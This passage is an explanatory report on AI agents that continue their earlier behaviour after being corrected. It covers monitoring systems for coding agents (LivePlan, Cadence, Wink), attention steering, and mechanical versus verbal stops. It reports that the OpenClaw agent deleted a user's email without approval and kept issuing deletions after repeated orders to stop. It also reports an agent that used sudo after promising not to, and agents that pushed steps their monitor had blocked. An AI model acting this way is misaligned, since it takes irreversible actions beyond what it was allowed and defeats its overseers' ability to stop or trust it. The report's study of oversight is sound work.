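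The models trained only on school maths, but they also improved at programming tasks whose details were revealed in pieces. The method cannot teach a model to solve a problem that it fails even when it gets all the information in one message. None of these tests involved a long agent session.

### Steering attention

He et al. developed SPAE ("Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence"), a method that changes how much attention a model pays to different parts of its context without training the model. The model first reads the context and quotes any unsupported claims by the user and any relevant information. It then reads the context again and answers, while the software reduces attention to the unsupported claims and increases attention to the relevant information.

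In the standard kind of attention layer, each token gets a share of a total of 100%. If a group of tokens has share s, multiplying its weights by λ changes that share to:

new share = λs / (1 + (λ − 1)s)

Suppose a user's claim has 40% of the attention and a relevant passage has 20%. The researchers set λ to 0.3 for claims in Qwen3.5-9B, which would reduce the claim's share to about 17% and raise the passage's share to 28%. The software would then raise the passage's share to its upper limit of 70%, leaving the claim with 7%.

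When a user's wrong claim conflicted with a supplied text, SPAE reduced the share of replies in which Qwen3.5-9B followed the user from 22.5% to 5.5%, and raised the share in which it followed the text from 44.0% to 58.2%. The share that followed neither, which includes replies where the model kept its original answer, rose from 33.5% to 36.3%. SPAE therefore reduced sycophancy in this test but did little about perseveration.

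SPAE reduced perseveration in at least one model when the claim and the text came after the model's first answer. With SPAE, Qwen3.8-27B followed the text in 75.3% of cases, so it kept its first answer in at most 24.7%, compared with 40.9% before. A prompt that explained the difference between evidence and unsupported claims had raised the share of cases in which the model followed the text from 31.2% to 61.3%.

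The steering has to reach the right words. When He and colleagues chose the same number of tokens at random, the benefit disappeared.

The main risk for people who correct agents is that SPAE could mistake a needed correction for pressure and weaken it. For example, a user who types "write the date as 2026-09-19" may give no evidence for it, and the model could label the instruction as an unsupported claim. The benchmark can't measure how often this would happen because it includes only questions that the model first answered correctly. SPAE also doesn't check whether the text it amplifies is true.

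### Advice during the run

Another approach has separate software watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) presents LivePlan, which does this for coding agents. It uses fixed rules to detect problems and a stronger language model to suggest what to do next.

LivePlan represents a run as a graph, with a point for each distinct action and an arrow to the action that came next. An arrow back to an earlier point means the agent has repeated itself, and repeated cycles count as a loop. If the next step would continue a loop or skip an essential stage, such as testing a fix, LivePlan blocks it and gives the agent advice. After five blocks in a row, it lets the step through. For milder problems, such as more than seven steps in a row spent looking for a bug, it lets the agent continue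 and adds advice to the transcript.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on the Python part of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems than SWE-bench Verified. The standard messages say, for example, that the agent has been repeating an action and should consider a better one.

| Agent's model | No help | Standard messages only | Stronger model's advice every five steps | LivePlan |
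|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8 | 25.0 | 28.8 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2 | 18.9 | 26.1 | 28.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5 | 54.2 | 54.5 | 58.0 |

The share of finished runs with a loop or a skipped stage fell from 56% to 34% on this benchmark and from 40% to 14% on SWE-bench Verified. These figures count loops and skipped stages together, so the reduction in loops alone could be larger or smaller.

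The standard messages produced only about a third of LivePlan's average gain. Telling an agent that it is repeating itself seems to help less than telling it what to do next. A stronger model gave the advice, so part of the gain may come from that model's better understanding of the bug.

A stronger adviser is not enough by itself. Liu and colleagues also tested SAGE, a method in which the same adviser reads a complete run and writes a new plan for a second one. With SAGE, two of the three agents solved fewer tasks than they did without help. In one case, the agent followed the plan and looked for a file that did not exist.

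Fixed rules can miss an agent that keeps a wrong diagnosis but tries a different edit each time, because no action repeats. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that LivePlan gave no guidance in 35 of 152 failed runs. In those runs, the agents had changed the wrong code, used faulty logic or fixed only part of the problem.

Their own system, also called Cadence, has a language model read the agent's recent steps. If the work is going reasonably well, Cadence lets the next action run and adds advice. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, Cadence discards the proposed action and has the agent write a new one. The first check comes after five steps. Each mild result lengthens the interval between checks by two steps, and a serious result resets it to five.

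A simple coding agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 17.0% of 300 tasks without help, 26.7% with LivePlan and 42.3% with Cadence. It solved 35.0% when Cadence could only add advice and 38.0% when Cadence always discarded the proposed action. An agent running the more capable GPT-5-mini improved less with Cadence, from 48.3% to 53.0%. Wang and colleagues did not measure repetition separately.

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors coding agents in everyday use at Meta. Loops occurred in about 5% of roughly 43,000 sessions. The rate was higher with Claude Opus 4.5 (3.6%) than with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2.2%), although Opus was better at following instructions.

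Wink checks an agent at regular intervals without pausing it, and adds hidden guidance to the agent's context if it finds a problem. A language model judged whether each agent had recovered, meaning that it had stopped the misbehaviour and made clear progress over the next 15 steps. In sessions with a single intervention, the model judged that 91% of all agents and 94% of those in loops had recovered.

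These rates probably overstate the effect of the guidance, because some agents would have recovered without it. An agent that continued to misbehave was also likely to get a second intervention, which removed it from the single-intervention group. In sessions with several interventions, the recovery rate was about 80%. People checked some of the judge's decisions and found that about 86% of its "recovered" labels were right.

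A 15-day randomised trial gives better evidence that Wink helped. Sessions with Wink had fewer failed tool calls, used less text and needed fewer interventions by engineers. But neither recovery nor fewer interventions shows that the agent finished the task correctly.

### Correct advice that agents did not carry out

LivePlan turned 244 failed runs into successes across the two benchmarks, but it turned 37 successes into failures. Liu and colleagues attribute nearly all of these failures to agents not following correct advice.

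In one case, an agent running MiniMax-M2.5 had been exploring a project for 14 steps when LivePlan advised it to start editing and named all five parts of the correct fix. The agent made some of the changes, later undid one that it decided was wrong, and submitted an incomplete fix. In a run without LivePlan, the agent explored for ten more steps and solved the problem. The interruption may have come before the agent understood the code well enough to use the advice.

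Wang and colleagues counted such cases among Cadence's failures. They examined 284 failed runs and assigned each a main cause.

| Main cause of failure | Share of the 284 runs |
|---|---|
| The agent carried out only part of valid advice | 39.4% |
| Cadence misdiagnosed the problem | 26.8% |
| Cadence found the cause but gave poor advice | 22.9% |
| The run ended before the first check | 8.1% |
| The agent showed no response to valid advice | 2.8% |

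Partly following advice usually differs from perseveration, because the agent may start on the new approach and then lose track of a step or make a new mistake. The eight runs in the last row are the closest match to perseveration, since the agent continued as if it had received no correction.

Those eight runs may understate the problem, because the researchers left out another 70 failures in which the agent ran out of steps, as a looping agent often would. LivePlan's records do contain clear cases of persistence, in which some agents kept proposing steps that LivePlan had refused until they reached its limit of five refusals and it let them continue.

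The two teams suggest different ways to improve follow-through, but neither has tested its proposal. Wang and colleagues propose keeping a checklist of the problems Cadence has raised and not letting the agent submit its final work until it has dealt with all of them. Liu and colleagues propose training agents on runs that include advice and rewarding them for acting on it.

### Comparison with treatment for aphasia

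Clinicians have also tried to treat perseveration directly. In 1987, Helm-Estabrooks, Emery and Albert described a programme for people with aphasia who repeat earlier words when they try to name something. The therapist explains the problem to the patient, points out perseveration when it happens, leaves pauses between items and gives cues to help the patient find the right word.

The closest parallel is between these cues and specific advice to an agent, because both make a better response easier to produce. In the trials of LivePlan, specific advice helped more than a general message about repetition. Pointing out the error is similar to a "do not repeat" instruction, which had no clear effect on repetition in the simulated office.

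The pauses have no such counterpart, because waiting changes nothing in a model's context. The parallel is therefore useful for finding remedies to try, but it is not evidence of a shared cause.

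## What this means for human oversight

When a person supervises an agent by typing to it, five things have to happen: the person notices the error, the correction reaches the model, it stays in the context, the agent's next action changes, and the person can check that it did. Perseveration is a failure of the fourth step, but failures at the other steps may look the same from outside.

### A chain with one weak link

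In the example below, all the probabilities are invented. Each one assumes that the earlier steps have gone right.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The person notices the error in time | 0.90 |
| The correction reaches the model before more harm is done | 0.95 |
| The correction is still in the context when the model acts | 0.95 |
| The next action follows the correction | 0.50 |
| The person can check the result | 0.90 |

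The correction changes the agent's behaviour in about 41% of cases (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.50), and the person can also confirm that it worked in about 37% of all cases. Raising the weakest step from 0.50 to 0.90 would increase that 37% to 66%, while making the other four steps perfect would increase it only to 50%.

Repeating a correction may help, depending on why it failed the first time. If each correction has an independent 50% chance of changing the next action, at least one of three will work 87.5% of the time. But if the model always follows corrections in half of all situations and never in the other half, three corrections work no better than one. Real models probably fall somewhere between these two cases. The solvers that Jiang and colleagues tested gained little after the first few rounds of feedback.

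The model's response to a correction will not always be the weakest step in oversight. For example, people may notice fewer errors when they approve fewer actions themselves. Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026) announces that the default permission setting in Claude Code is now "auto mode", which requires fewer approvals from the user.

### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, could not stop an agent that was deleting her email. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program she ran on a Mac mini and controlled from her phone through WhatsApp.

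Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of the conversation. She had asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox, which was far larger, the agent started deleting emails without asking. A comment in one of its commands described a "nuclear option" of deleting everything from before 15 February that was not on a keep list.

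At 6:00 pm, Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. Yue ran to the Mac mini and ended the agent's processes by hand.

She blamed compaction. The large inbox had filled the model's context, so OpenClaw replaced older parts of the conversation with a summary, and "it lost my original instruction".

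The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that when Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." It admitted to deleting and archiving hundreds of emails, said it had saved the rule to its memory, and promised this would not happen again.

That reply does not contradict Yue's explanation. Her question restated the rule, so the agent could have "remembered" it from the question alone. The reply is not evidence that the rule was in the context while the agent was deleting emails.

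### Lost instruction, undelivered messages or perseveration

A lost instruction could explain why the deletions began, but not why they continued after Yue told the agent to stop. Her messages may not have reached the model. OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026), a copy of OpenClaw's documentation kept by a related project, lists "collect" as the default setting in January 2026. Under this setting, the software holds any message that arrives while the agent is working and delivers it after the run ends, so the model would not see a user's repeated "do not do that" until then.

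OpenClaw also had a list of words that ended a run immediately, but Yue's messages did not match it. OpenClaw's later change, *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, shows that a message previously had to consist entirely of "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt", or the command `/stop`, so "STOP OPENCLAW" failed because of the extra word.

The change added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything" to the list. The release notes for version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026) also include "do not do that". All three of Yue's orders to stop would now match, which suggests the developers were responding to her case.

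The model may also have perseverated. Another setting, "steer", passed new messages to the model between tool calls. If Yue was using it, the model probably received at least one of her orders before it sent another delete command. That would meet all three conditions for perseveration, because the order would have been in the context, it ruled out further deletions, and stopping requires no special ability.

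| Explanation | What it could explain | Evidence for it | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost instruction | Why the agent began deleting without approval | Yue's account, and the size of the inbox | The summary that replaced the earlier conversation |
| Undelivered messages | Why the agent continued after 6:01 | The default setting, and the short list of stop words | Yue's settings and the delivery log |
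| Perseveration | Why the agent continued after 6:01 | None that excludes the other explanations | The context the model received before each later command |

The public record is too thin to tell with confidence whether the deletions continued because messages went undelivered or because the model perseverated. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* notes that there are no public session logs, full prompts or post-mortem from the developers. The default setting makes undelivered messages the more likely cause, but Yue may have changed that setting. So while the case is good evidence that supervision by message can fail, it is weak evidence that models perseverate.

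### Why compaction is a problem for oversight

Compaction can remove a rule without the user noticing. Yue's instruction would still have been visible in WhatsApp, even if the model's context no longer contained it. Someone reading the chat would have had no reason to repeat the rule.

An agent that forgets part of its task can be more dangerous than one that forgets all of it. If Yue's agent had forgotten everything about the inbox, it would have had no reason to delete anything. But it seems to have remembered the goal of clearing out old email, a cut-off date and a keep list, and forgotten the condition that made the task safe.

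A small test will not reveal this problem. The test inbox may never have filled the context. If so, weeks of good results showed only that the agent followed the rule when it was present, not that the rule would remain in context after compaction. A better test would use enough email to trigger compaction, prevent the agent from deleting anything, and then check whether it still asked for approval.

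Saving the rule in a separate memory file helps, because the software can reload the file into the context after compaction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* lists this among the safeguards that would have been available to Yue. But the model can still fail to follow a rule in its context. It is safer to give the agent permission to read email but not delete it, and to have separate software carry out deletions after the user approves them, because this limit holds whatever the context contains.

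### Verbal and mechanical stops

A verbal stop is a message that the model has to receive, interpret and act on. Yue's messages were verbal stops, and they may not have reached the model. A mechanical stop ends the run through other software or by cutting the power, regardless of what the model does. Ending the processes on the Mac mini was a mechanical stop.

A mechanical stop and a request to the model can look the same to a user. In OpenClaw, typing "stop" by itself is mechanical, because ordinary code recognises the word and ends the run. "Stop deleting my emails" is not on the expanded list of stop phrases in the code change, so it would go to the model as an ordinary message. Strict matching keeps the software from halting on "don't stop until you finish". But a frightened user is unlikely to remember the exact wording, so a clearly labelled stop button is better.

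OpenClaw has since made it easier for messages to reach the model. RealVco's *v2026.4.29* (2026) records that "steer" became the default in April 2026. According to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, the model now receives a new message after the current tool calls finish and before its next step. This removes a long delay, but the message still does not mechanically stop the agent. If a single command is deleting emails in a loop, the loop can finish before the model receives the order to stop. Even once the order arrives, stopping depends on whether the model follows it.

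In the invented example, a message changed the agent's behaviour in 41% of cases. Suppose the person also has a stop button that works 98% of the time. If they notice 90% of errors and press the button as soon as they notice one, they would halt the agent in about 88% of cases (0.90 × 0.98). Most of the remaining failures would be errors that nobody noticed.

A mechanical stop cannot restore deleted emails, and it may leave a job half done. It also has to stop everything the agent has started. OpenClaw's `/stop` command, for example, also ends any other agents the run has launched and clears queued messages. The person still has to redirect the agent afterwards.

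### What the EU and Microsoft require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to detect problems, resist the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

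These duties do not apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A personal email assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

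Article 14 does not say whether a typed request to the model would count as a "similar procedure". The evidence that in-context correction often fails is a good reason not to rely on one. The words "safe state" also matter, because ending a process halfway through a bank transfer or a database change could cause a new problem.

Microsoft's September 2026 draft code of conduct bars the company's own models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told Reuters that it was a constitution of sorts for future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The 37-page draft is intended to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*), so it is not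 evidence of how current models behave.

A model could follow the rule against resisting shutdown and still perseverate, because it may send the next command as if nobody had objected without doing anything to prevent a shutdown. The rule against hiding reasoning could help a supervisor check what the agent intends, but the supervisor also needs to check what it does, as with the agent that wrote that it would work without `sudo` and then used `sudo` again.

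### Supervising an agent in practice

The agent's next relevant action is the most reliable sign of whether a correction has worked. An apology or a promise is weak evidence, as the `sudo` case shows. After forbidding deletions, the supervisor should check the agent's commands and the mailbox, because the agent's report could be wrong.

A correction should include the right answer if the supervisor knows it. In Tran's trivia experiment, supplying the answer repaired far more errors than objecting alone. If the supervisor doesn't know the answer, a test result or specific evidence may help more than another objection.

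Some evidence favors correcting early. In the failed command-line runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, the first visible sign of trouble typically came after the run could no longer be recovered, so a supervisor who waits for an error message may be too late. On a risky task, it makes sense to review the plan and the first few actions. But nobody has run a trial that gives the same correction at different times, and one LivePlan run failed after an interruption that may have come too soon.

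If the same correction fails twice, it is probably better for the supervisor to start a new conversation that includes the right information and leaves out the failed attempt than to reword the correction again. Shnaidman found that removing the earlier conversation worked far more reliably than retracting a false claim within it. The new context must still describe any remaining damage, because agents in Pakhomov and colleagues' experiment did worse when their history hid an unresolved error. After the inbox incident, for instance, a new agent would need to know that hundreds of emails were in the trash.

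Before giving an agent access to anything valuable, the user should test the mechanical stop from the device they will use and learn any exact wording it needs. Tom's Hardware reports that readers told Yue afterwards about OpenClaw's built-in "stop" message, which would probably have ended the run from her phone.

### Reasons not to make agents obey every message

In the coding sessions that had a visible resolution, the agent usually fixed the problem after the developer objected, and most breakdowns did no harm beyond lost time and trust. Correcting the agent by message is therefore a reasonable way to supervise work that is easy to undo. Extra safeguards are most valuable where a single failure could do serious harm, as with deleting files, sending messages or spending money.

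People also give wrong corrections, and models often accept them. Training an agent to comply more readily could make this worse. An agent should be able to question a claim such as "the bug is in this file" and run a test before acting on it. It has much less reason to question an order to stop, because an unnecessary pause usually wastes some time, while a mistaken deletion may be permanent. Stopping can still cause problems, for example halfway through a database change, so the agent may need to report what it has left unfinished.

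Obeying every message is also dangerous because some messages come from people with no right to give orders. An email could contain hidden instructions to the agent, a risk that readers pointed out to Yue after the incident. Legitimate users can also have different permissions, and in a shared conversation, OpenClaw's "steer" setting can let one person influence actions that use another person's access. Its documentation gives the example of Bob guiding an agent that has permissions Alice holds and Bob does not.

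The software should therefore check who sent a message before the model acts on it. It could let anyone in a shared conversation pause the agent, but accept new instructions about Alice's email only from Alice.
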